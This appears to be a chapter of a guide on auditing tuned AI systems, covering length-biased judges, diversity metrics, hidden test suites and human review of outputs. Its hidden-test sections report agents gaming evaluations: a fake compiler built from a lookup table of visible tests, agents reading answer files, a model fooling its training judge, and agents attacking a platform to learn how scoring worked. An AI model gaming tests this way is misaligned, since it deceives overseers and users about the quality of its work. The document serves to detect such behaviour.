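*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to separate the effect of length on a judge's choices from the effect of content. The first compares an answer with a version expanded mostly with filler, and the second compares a complete answer with a shortened one that leaves content out. A judge that responds only to length picks the longer answer in both tests, while a judge that responds to content picks it only in the second.

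Three of the five judges favoured the padded answers, with bias values from 0.24 to 0.44 (zero means no preference). These three also picked the complete answer over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so they responded to content as well as length. The Claude judge slightly preferred the unpadded answers (−0.12) and picked the complete ones 96% of the time. *Penalizing Length* (2025) makes a similar distinction for translation metrics, with one test that adds correct content and another that varies only the wordiness.

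An evaluator can run both tests on the judge used for tuning, then report the gain with and without controlling for length. If the gain remains after controlling for length, it probably reflects more than longer outputs. If it disappears, the evaluator needs to check whether the extra text contains anything the user wanted.

### The effective number of ideas

A system tuned for a high score may settle on a few answers that reliably earn it. Counting distinct ideas can reveal this, but a simple count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as one that appears in most responses. The *effective number of ideas* takes their shares into account:

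effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of responses that express a given idea, and the sum is over all the ideas. If every idea is equally common, the result equals the number of ideas.

Suppose a system writes ten metaphors about time. Eight compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64, and exp(0.64) is 1.9. A system that wrote five river metaphors and five thief metaphors would score almost the same, 2.0, although it has two equally common ideas and the first system has a single dominant one. Also reporting the share of the most common idea, 80% for the first system and 50% for the second, makes the difference clear.

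Responses that list several answers can inflate the effective number. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each compared time to. The effective number was 6.23, but it fell to 1.86 when they excluded 132 responses that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. A prompt that encouraged lists would raise the effective number even if the first metaphor in every response was still a river.

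### An audit of prompts meant to increase diversity

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording a prompt makes responses more diverse. Jiang and colleagues (2025) had argued that language models give increasingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that solving this would require developers to change how they train models. Rewording prompts would be a much easier fix.

The baseline prompt asked for a metaphor about one of 12 topics, such as love, travel or the Internet. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five alternatives. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. They fixed the topics and wordings in advance, so the gains cannot be explained by choosing wordings that happened to produce good results. Each of the 15 models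 gave 50 responses for every combination of topic and wording.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured diversity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. One measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, is the average dissimilarity between pairs of responses. The other two, effective rank and participation ratio, estimate how many independent directions the responses vary in. They applied all three measures within each model, between the models' average responses, and to all the responses pooled. With 12 topics, this gave 108 comparisons with the baseline for each new wording.

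Each wording beat the baseline in 79.6% to 91.7% of its 108 comparisons, and in 81.5% to 96.3% with a second embedding model from a different company. These percentages make the evidence look broader than it is, because the comparisons reuse the same 12 topics. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also ran tests that treated each topic as one observation. Within models and in the pooled responses, 25 of 30 tests showed an improvement on all 12 topics (p = 0.0002 for each). The differences between models grew less, and on Rao's measure they did not grow consistently.

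The size of the gain depended on the measure. For the poet prompt, the pooled responses improved by 30% on Rao's measure, 175% on effective rank and 224% on participation ratio. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than any one percentage.

The prompts also changed the length of the responses, which could have affected the embeddings. The median length ranged from 0.74 times the baseline for the poet prompt to 3.01 times for a prompt that asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. But the poet prompt, which had the shortest responses, had the largest diversity gain, and across topics and wordings, longer responses tended to have smaller gains on Rao's measure. Added length therefore cannot explain the results, though shorter responses may look more diverse because they contain less shared filler.

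More varied vocabulary could also have raised the scores without adding any ideas. To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read the responses and assign each one a core idea, without using embeddings. They did this for the baseline and two of the new prompts, with two samples of 100 responses per topic, and kept only ideas that appeared at least 10 times in a sample.

| | Baseline | Poet prompt | Prompt to avoid the usual metaphor |
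|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Share of the most common idea, among classified responses | 48% | 34% | 35% |

The most common idea became less dominant, but the rise in the effective number of ideas could easily be due to chance (the smallest p-value was 0.39). The share of responses that fitted none of the kept ideas also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses might contain many rare new ideas or only variation that can't be classified. We can't tell which from the labels, partly because the minimum of 10 responses per idea limits each sample to 10 ideas.

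Schaeffer and colleagues therefore claim only that the prompts raised diversity as measured by embeddings and reduced reliance on the most common idea among classified responses. It remains unresolved whether the metaphors were as good as before, or more creative in a way that people value. Before recommending one of these prompts, an evaluator would still need to get quality ratings and read the outputs.

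Embeddings alone could not answer the question. In the same study, Schaeffer and colleagues also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, some expressing the same idea and some different ideas. The same-idea pair had the higher embedding similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Different wording or a different strategy

The difference between varied wording and varied ideas is easier to study in mathematics, where two correct solutions can use different methods. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 17 people judge whether the solutions in each of 80 correct pairs used the same approach. Each pair received two independent labels, which agreed 80% of the time.

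Two common measures, overlap in word pairs and distance between embeddings, often disagreed with these labels. Correct solutions to a problem share much of their text even when their methods differ, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer in the same way. Rewording makes solutions that use the same method look less alike. When Lee and colleagues paraphrased solutions without changing the method, even small edits, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, put pairs with the same method further apart than pairs with different methods.

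For a larger test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels 85% of the time. All five diversity measures they tested, including two designed for mathematics, could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two. They were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. An evaluator could therefore use such measures to detect a collapse onto one method, but not to confirm a modest increase in variety.

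Training a model to score well on these measures made the problem worse. Lee and colleagues trained two models to solve mathematical problems, rewarding either correctness alone or both correctness and diversity. They then counted how many approaches there were, on average, among 16 correct solutions to the same problem.

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
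| None (before training) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Correctness and varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Correctness and varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| Correctness and varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than it had before training. With the smaller model, two of the three diversity rewards did slightly better than a reward for correctness alone, but with the larger model all three did worse. The reward for varied wording kept the wording varied, but when the score for varied wording rose later in training, 80.6% of the rise came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

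Rewarding the number of approaches directly did not work either. Lee and colleagues used a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to group the solutions during training, and rewarded correct solutions whose approach was rare. In one version, the training judge's count was 1.79, compared with 1.70 for the model trained on correctness alone. The count from GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, was 1.50, down from 1.79. The trained model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the training judge classified as different. Counting with a language model therefore loses the main advantage of a structural measure, and the evaluator needs a second labeller that is not used in tuning.

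### Choosing a diversity measure

Embedding measures work better on some tasks than others. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the Vendi score to compare sets of research proposals. The score resembles the effective number of ideas but is calculated from the similarities between texts, so nobody has to sort them into categories first. Five experts judged which set in each pair was more diverse, and the Vendi score matched their judgements 87% of the time. Research proposals on a topic may share less text than correct solutions to one equation, which would make differences in content easier to detect. As with the image reward models, an evaluator could first test a measure on a few dozen human-labelled pairs from the same task.

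Chen, He and colleagues compared three kinds of diversity measure on 58,090 responses: scores from a language-model judge, distances between embeddings, and the share of text without matching word runs. The responses came from 60 combinations of three models, four sets of tasks and five ways of generating text. The table shows the rank correlations between the measures, first for the average scores of these combinations and then for individual sets of ten responses.

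| Measures compared | Averages of the 60 combinations | Individual sets of ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Judge and word runs | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Embeddings and word runs | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Random noise does not explain these moderate correlations, because each measure ranked the 60 combinations almost identically on two random halves of the prompts (correlations of at least 0.97). Instead, the measures respond to different aspects of diversity. For example, the word-run measure is already close to its maximum for sets that the judge rates only 2 or 3 out of 5, so it cannot register much further improvement.

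The judge is not a reliable standard for the other two. When five language models rated the same 95 sets of responses, their agreement was 0.39 for diversity, 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's main judge gave higher diversity scores than the other four and agreed with them only weakly.

Very poor writing can also score high for originality. One of the methods asks a model for several candidate responses at once, with a probability for each. On creative-writing tasks, it raised a small model's novelty score from 1.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while the quality score fell from 4.0 to 1.1. This method would have ranked first in an audit that measured only how unusual the responses were.

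## Auditing programs and agents with hidden tests

An evaluator can check a program more directly than an essay, by running it. As in the earlier database example, the evaluator compares pass rates on a *visible suite* of tests, which the agent can run while it works, and a *hidden suite*, which the agent never sees.

This check predates coding agents. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied tools that automatically repair faulty programs. Earlier studies had used the same tests to guide the repairs and to judge them, so they could not distinguish a correct repair from one that only passed those tests. Smith and colleagues judged the repairs with an independent test suite.

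### Building a hidden suite

Every hidden test must follow from the specification, the written description of what the program should do. Otherwise, an agent may fail only because it could not guess an unstated requirement. For each task in SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program that passes both suites, which proves that one program can satisfy all the tests.

A reference program can pass tests that check for behaviour the specification does not require. SQL databases, for example, may return rows in any order unless the query asks for a particular one. A test that expects the reference program's order would fail a correct database. To catch such tests, an evaluator can trace each test to a sentence in the specification, or have a second programmer write a solution from the specification alone.

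Names missing from the specification cause similar failures. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents work through a series of requests on the same codebase. Two models' pass rates on later requests rose by 4 to 5 points when the tests for earlier requests were visible, partly because those tests contained names and conventions that the later tests relied on. If a hidden test depends on a function's name, the specification should give that name.

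Hidden tests should also combine features, because users do. A program with 15 features has 105 possible pairs and 455 possible groups of three, far more than most visible suites can cover. SpecBench combines features in most of its hidden tests but in none of its visible ones.

Another group of tests should check what the program must refuse to do. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers targeted a suite of more than 900 valid C programs, and the compiler passes all of them. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The hidden-test score is probably too high, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests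 came from the suite that the developers had already used.

When a task has few hidden tests, each one has a large effect on the pass rate. SpecBench averages 93 hidden tests per task but has only 11 for the SQL database task, so a single test changes that task's pass rate by about 9 percentage points.

### Results from SpecBench

SpecBench, published in May 2026, has 30 tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which they ran with several models. A search procedure prompted each agent repeatedly and decided which version of the program to develop further. The main measure is:

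gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

For the SQL program described earlier, the gap is 100 − 35 = 65 points. The agents start with unfinished code that presumably passes almost no tests, so the transferred gain is about 35 ÷ 100 = 0.35. A small gap is reassuring only if both pass rates are high. Some compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, while hidden pass rates varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

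Task size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Larger tasks also differ in other ways. For example, seven of the nine smallest use Python, and none of the largest do. Repeated runs cannot separate these differences from the effect of size, because they reuse the same 30 tasks.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had a gap. The search procedure had no consistent effect on the gap. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with all three procedures. Codex's gap was largest with a procedure that refines a single line of versions and keeps the version with the best visible score, while OpenCode's was largest with a procedure that explores several branches.

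More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap grew. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a clearer increase. In that study, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of these kernels may have been genuinely faster but too small a part of the training to affect its overall speed.

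The worst program in SpecBench was a fake compiler written by Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote code to look them up. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose by visible score and kept the table. An evaluator who saves earlier versions can recover a better program as well as detect the exploit.

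Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in the SQL database, or the program failed on unusual inputs.

### Gaps without exploitation

A weak but honest programmer would pass a smaller share of Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests than of their visible ones, because the hidden tests are harder. Zhao and colleagues, however, treat any positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests. Suppose a programmer implements each feature correctly 90% of the time, and each visible test needs one feature while each hidden test needs four. If the errors are independent, a programmer who has never seen a test would pass 90% of the visible tests and 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the hidden ones, a gap of 24 points.

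When an agent passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is the share of hidden tests it fails. The main trends then mean that agents fail more of these harder tests on large programs, and that weaker models fail more of them than stronger ones. Both trends would be likely without any exploitation.

One of SpecBench's experiments supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. The SQL database's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, or by about three of its 11 hidden tests, which suggests that the agent could combine the features once the tests required it. But the C compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and several other gaps barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are difficult to implement.

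In the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 hidden tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program but rejected nothing would score about 20 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Failing to reject invalid programs is a real fault, but it would not necessarily result from tuning to the visible tests.

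Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers also wrote code that overfitted the tests, and that automatic repair tools overfitted no worse than the novices did.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) measured how often code fixes that passed generated tests failed hidden ones. It used 449 real software issues and a separate program that generated tests for each. Of the 229 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 58 of 176 (33.0%). Neither model had yet revised its fixes in response to the generated tests, so these failures came from weak fixes and incomplete tests.

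### Controls for difficulty

To find out how much of a gap comes from optimising against the visible tests, an evaluator can run the same agent without them. The agent gets the same specification and the same amount of computing, and both resulting programs go through both suites. The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers:

| | Visible pass rate | Hidden pass rate | Gap | Transferred gain |
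|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the visible tests | 80% | 50% | 30 points | |
| With them, result A | 98% | 68% | 48 − 18 = 30 points | 18 ÷ 18 = 1 |
| With them, result B | 98% | 50% | 48 points | 0 ÷ 18 = 0 |
| With them, result C | 98% | 35% | 63 points | −15 ÷ 18 = −0.8 |

In result A, the visible tests helped the agent write a better program, and the 30-point gap reflects only the difficulty of the hidden tests. In result B, the extra visible passes brought no improvement on the hidden tests. In result C, the agent wrote a worse program because it had the visible tests. Several runs of each version would be needed to rule out chance. SpecBench did not include this control, so we cannot tell from its gaps which result is typical.

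A third suite, made up of hidden single-feature tests as easy as the visible ones, would help to identify the fault. The lookup-table compiler would fail them because it had memorised particular inputs. The SQL database would probably pass most of them and fail only on queries that combined features.

As another kind of control, *BOBA* has agents continue from either agent-written or human-written code and grades both versions with the same hidden tests. Making the earlier tests visible raised both pass rates, but the gap between them changed by only −0.4 to +1.5 points, and every interval included zero. Test difficulty should largely cancel out in the same way, since the tests are the same for both versions.

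An agent's failure rate can rise after it revises its work even if more of its fixes are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes about the SWE-bench study that revision changes both the number of failures and the number of fixes that pass the visible tests. Suppose revision gets another 40 of Claude's fixes through the generated tests, and half of these also pass the hidden tests. The failure rate would rise from 50 in 229 (21.8%) to 70 in 269 (26.0%), although 20 more fixes would pass both suites. Evaluators should therefore report the number of fixes that pass both suites alongside the failure rate.

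### Hidden data of matched difficulty

Another way to control for difficulty is to make the hidden items about as hard as the visible ones. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three machine-learning tasks on synthetic data. Each task has a planted shortcut that works on the public test data but not on the hidden data. In one task, the rows come from different sources, such as users, and each source adds its own fixed amount to the number the agent must predict. An agent can learn these amounts from the training data and apply them to the public test data, which contains the same sources. The hidden data has new sources, so the learned amounts do not help there.

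A model that doesn't use the shortcut should make errors of about the same size on both sets, so a large gap is better evidence of exploitation here than in SpecBench.

Two language-model judges labelled the runs of seven agents, and 57.1% of their decisions were that the agent's final solution exploited the task. These runs had much larger gaps:

| Type of task | Judges' label | Median gap | Share of cases worse on hidden data |
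|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting numbers (difference in error) | Exploitation | 1.005 | 100.0% |
| Predicting numbers (difference in error) | No exploitation | 0.012 | 72.4% |
| Classification (difference in accuracy) | Exploitation | 0.250 | 96.3% |
| Classification (difference in accuracy) | No exploitation | 0.005 | 69.4% |

The judges saw the hidden scores before choosing a label, and their instructions told them to count a characteristic drop on the hidden data as exploitation, so the table does not show that they could recognise exploitation independently. Prasad and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a check that the labels are coherent, not as independent validation. A stronger test would have judges label the code without seeing any scores, then compare the labels with the gaps.

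About 70% of the runs without exploitation also did slightly worse on the hidden data than on the public data, which is the usual small loss after choosing a solution by its public score.

Telling agents not to use solutions that would not generalise reduced the rate at which they exploited shortcuts only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so the hidden data was still needed.

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, November 2026) found far fewer problems. It describes Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 machine-learning papers that AI agents turned into research tasks. In each task, an agent tries to beat the paper's method. It can test its work on a visible set of evaluations, and the finished method is then scored on a hidden set. The design rules require the two sets to be equally difficult, with similar amounts of data and the same kind of procedure. If the hidden set were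 harder, every method would score worse on it, and the gap between visible and hidden scores would be uninformative.

Lu and colleagues ran models from seven providers on ten of the tasks. Some runs started from the paper's method, and others had to design a method from scratch.

| | Starting from the paper's method | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between visible and hidden gains | 0.57 | 0.69 |
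| Runs with a visible gain but a hidden loss | 8% | 5% |
| Runs that beat the paper's method on the hidden set | 84% | 74% |

Most visible gains therefore reflected some improvement on the hidden set. The results do not show how much of each gain carried over. A gain of 10 points on the visible set and 1 point on the hidden set would not count as a reversal, and halving every hidden gain would leave the rank correlation unchanged. Comparing the average visible gain with the average hidden gain would answer this question.

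The 5% to 8% in Scientist World is compatible with the 57.1% in BaitBench, because the two studies gave agents different opportunities to exploit metrics and counted different things. Prasad and colleagues planted an easy shortcut in every BaitBench task, while Scientist World's designers tried to remove shortcuts.

The hidden evaluations in Scientist World may also miss some exploitation. Many of them score the same outputs again or divide them differently, so they are better at detecting overfitting than flaws in the metric. AI agents built the visible and hidden evaluations without human review, and an agent that misunderstood the research question could have made the same mistake in both. Hidden tests that closely resemble the visible ones make a gap between visible and hidden scores easier to interpret, but they reveal fewer kinds of flaw. An evaluator can use both matched tests and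 tests that combine features, and report their results separately.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A program can also pass a hidden test without doing what the user asked. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 54 tasks in speeding up vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. Each task described a particular bottleneck. An agent passed the speed test if its version was at least as fast as a human expert's, with a 5% allowance for noise. A language-model judge then checked whether the agent's changes addressed the same bottleneck as the expert's.

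Claude Code succeeded on speed in seven of the 15 SGLang tasks, but addressed the right bottleneck in only four of those seven. The other three agents had no such gap on SGLang. On the 39 vLLM tasks, the gap ranged from 2.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

Nangia and colleagues call the extra successes "lucky wins", but some may be useful, since a user who only wants a faster system may not care which part of the code changed. Others may not be improvements, because an agent that changed nothing useful could still fall within the allowance if the expert's change made the system less than 5% faster. Comparing each version with the original system, as well as with the expert's, would reveal this. Passing tests also cannot show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, which depends on a person reading it.

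### Keeping the tests out of reach

Hidden tests are an independent check only if the system cannot access them or learn from their results. Telling the system not to look at them is not enough. BaitBench's public test file included the correct answers, and the instructions allowed agents to use them only through the scoring program. In the classification task, agents frequently read the answers directly and used them to compare candidate models.

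Agents may also look for information about the scoring itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Evaluators therefore have to protect the scoring program and its records as well as the tests.

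Grading can accidentally expose the hidden tests to the agent. In an early run of *BOBA*, the researchers graded a request by copying the hidden tests into the agent's workspace, then saved the workspace without removing them, so the agent could see them while working on the next request. For the main experiment, they saved the agent's code before any hidden material entered the workspace, and graded a disposable copy.

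Lu and colleagues use a similar procedure in Scientist World. The hidden evaluation is absent while the agent works. Once the agent declares its method finished, the software locks the method and adds the evaluation from a clean copy. If the evaluation crashes, the agent gets up to five turns to fix problems such as missing packages, with the method still locked. If that fails, the agent gets three more turns in which it can change the method, and the software flags those turns in the record. An evaluator should report flagged runs separately, because the agent changed its method after the hidden evaluation had begun.

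These precautions suggest a simple order of work:

1. Store the hidden tests, scoring program and past results where the agent has no access.
2. When the agent finishes, save its program and prevent further changes.
3. Run a copy of the program against a clean copy of the hidden tests, in a new environment.
4. Save the results outside the agent's workspace, and delete the graded copy.
5. Keep scores and error messages from the agent until all its work is complete.

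As with any audit metric, developers must also avoid tuning on the hidden suite. If they have used its results to choose among agents, prompts or versions of a program, they need new tests for the final audit. The SWE-bench study shows why. When its researchers let models see the official tests for an issue during repair, some fixes passed those tests but failed withheld tests that checked whether existing features still worked. An evaluator who expects several rounds of development can split the hidden tests into sets at the start and use a new set for each round.

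## Reading a sample of outputs by hand

A hidden test or a word count detects only the kind of problem it was designed to detect. A person reading the outputs can notice other kinds, such as the empty rubric in Wahi's optimisation loop or the wrong variety of Arabic at WMT25.

Reading is slow, so the evaluator can read only a small share of the outputs, and how they choose that share limits what the results can show.

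### Random and targeted samples

An evaluator needs a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, and a targeted sample to find problems. The targeted sample consists of the outputs where exploitation is most likely: those whose target score rose most over the baseline, and those on which the target and audit metrics disagree, such as translations that gained on COMET but lost on chrF.

The evaluator should report the random and targeted samples separately, because the targeted one exaggerates how common a problem is. Suppose 40 of a system's 1,000 outputs are bad, and the 50 outputs with the largest gains on the target metric include 20 of them. A random sample of 50 would contain two bad outputs on average. Pooling the samples would then give a rate of 22%, when the true rate is 4%.

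Weighting is the only safe way to combine them. The evaluator reads the 50 targeted outputs and a random 50 of the remaining 950, then weights each group by its size. If 20 of the first group and one of the second are bad, the estimate is:

(50 × 40% + 950 × 2%) ÷ 1,000 = 3.9%

This estimate is fragile, since the single bad output in the second group counts as 19.

### What a clean sample rules out

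If a share *p* of all outputs is bad, a random sample of *n* outputs contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Random outputs read, all clean | Upper 95% limit on the share that is bad | Chance that such a sample would include a problem affecting 1% of outputs |
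|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

If a random sample of 50 outputs contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. One failure among the 50 would raise that limit to about 9%. If even a 1% failure rate would matter, a random sample needs hundreds of outputs, and a targeted sample is more likely to include a failure.

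The rule assumes that the outputs are independent. An evaluator learns less from 50 summaries of the same five articles than from 50 summaries of different articles. The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every bad output, but readers often miss some.

### Blinding, baseline outputs and written criteria

Readers should not know which system produced an output. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) measured how much labels affect people's judgements of how well a passage imitates a literary style. People chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. A label saying "new prompt" could easily sway a developer who hopes that the prompt has worked.

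Mixing new and baseline outputs in random order helps keep readers blind to the source and gives the evaluator a rate to compare with. If readers find an invented fact in 6 of 50 new outputs and in 5 of 50 baseline outputs, the tuning is probably not the cause. Readers can still recognise the new system's outputs by their length or layout, so it helps to ask them afterwards to guess which outputs came from it.

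Readers also need written criteria, because different questions about the same outputs can produce opposite rankings. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 people compare AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged a model's direct answers less human-like than the real ones in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred those same AI answers in 60.4%. Both questions appeared on one screen, so people's response to one may have influenced their response to the other. If readers are told only to pick the "better" answer, some might reward natural writing and others usefulness.

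The criteria should define a bad output and give examples, but the form also needs a space for anything else the reader notices, because the main advantage of reading over a metric is that a reader can notice problems the criteria don't cover. Asking readers to write down their reasons also helps reveal these problems. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a blind comparison of human and AI prose, required a reason for every choice. The researchers ran the reasons through an AI detector and excluded participants who had used a language model to write them. Without this precaution, participants can submit a model's judgements as their own.

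At least two people should judge each output separately before they discuss it. The share of outputs on which they agree can be misleading when bad outputs are rare. Suppose two readers each flag 10 of 100 outputs, but only 5 of the same ones. They agree on 90 outputs, although they agree on only 5 of the 15 that either of them flagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

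kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low value often means a criterion is vague, and the outputs that were rated differently usually show which one.

Kappa can also measure agreement between human readers and an automatic evaluator. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) checked its evaluator on 200 responses, sampled across the range of ratings it had given. Four of the researchers independently judged whether each response followed the user's stated preference, and their majority vote agreed with the evaluator at a kappa of 0.85. Outside readers would have made the check stronger, since the researchers had an interest in the result.

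People are often less consistent than models, so a human audit needs more than one reader. In a small case study of conference reviews, *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found that a GPT model's reviews had nearly a quarter as much noise as human reviews. Consistency is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

### Maintainers' review of AI-written patches

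In March 2026, METR published a study based on reading outputs by hand from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. For each issue, an agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR wanted to know how many of the patches that pass would satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge a change into the code.

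Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know where each patch came from. For the main result, METR counted every patch that failed the automated grader as one the maintainers would reject. A check on failing patches for 27 issues found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

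As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers this strict would also reject some good AI patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34% would become an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjustment reduced the average gap between the grader and the maintainers from 34.9 points to 24.2 (standard error 2.7). The average rates in this table follow from those two gaps and are approximate:

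| | Patches passing the grader | Patches maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the human control | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted for the human control | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* states the main result in its title. Based on the averages above, maintainers would reject about 60% of passing patches before the adjustment and 42% after it. Without the human patches, an auditor would have attributed a good deal of ordinary disagreement among reviewers to the agents.

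The control has only 47 patches, so the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's standard error leaves this uncertainty out and therefore understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap. Dividing by 0.54 instead of 0.68 would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and dividing by 0.80 would widen it to about 29, so there is still a gap in both cases.

The maintainers gave a main reason for most of their rejections:

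- The patch did not fix the issue, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons call for different remedies. Patches that pass the tests without fixing the issue suggest that the tests are incomplete, while a clearer prompt might get an agent to follow a project's conventions. The mix of reasons also differed between models, which the acceptance rate alone would not have shown. Claude Opus 4 did little better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall, but more of its failures were due only to code quality.

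Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the agents lacked the ability to write acceptable patches. The study covers 3 of the 12 projects in one benchmark. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

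The gap shows how much the tests leave out, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because the agents may never have been tuned on those tests. To find out whether tuning had widened the gap, an evaluator would have to review patches from before and after tuning in the same way.

### When readers' standards become a metric

Maintainers' time is scarce, so one option is to write their standards down once and automate the grading. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. More than 20 maintainers designed tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote the grading criteria. Software tests check some of the criteria and a language model checks others. A patch that fails any criterion designated a "blocker"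 scores zero.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both.

The benchmark captures far more of a maintainer's judgement than the SWE-bench tests do. But no maintainer reads the new patches, so a fault that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria can pass unnoticed. Developers can also train or choose models to score well on the benchmark, which then becomes a target metric itself.

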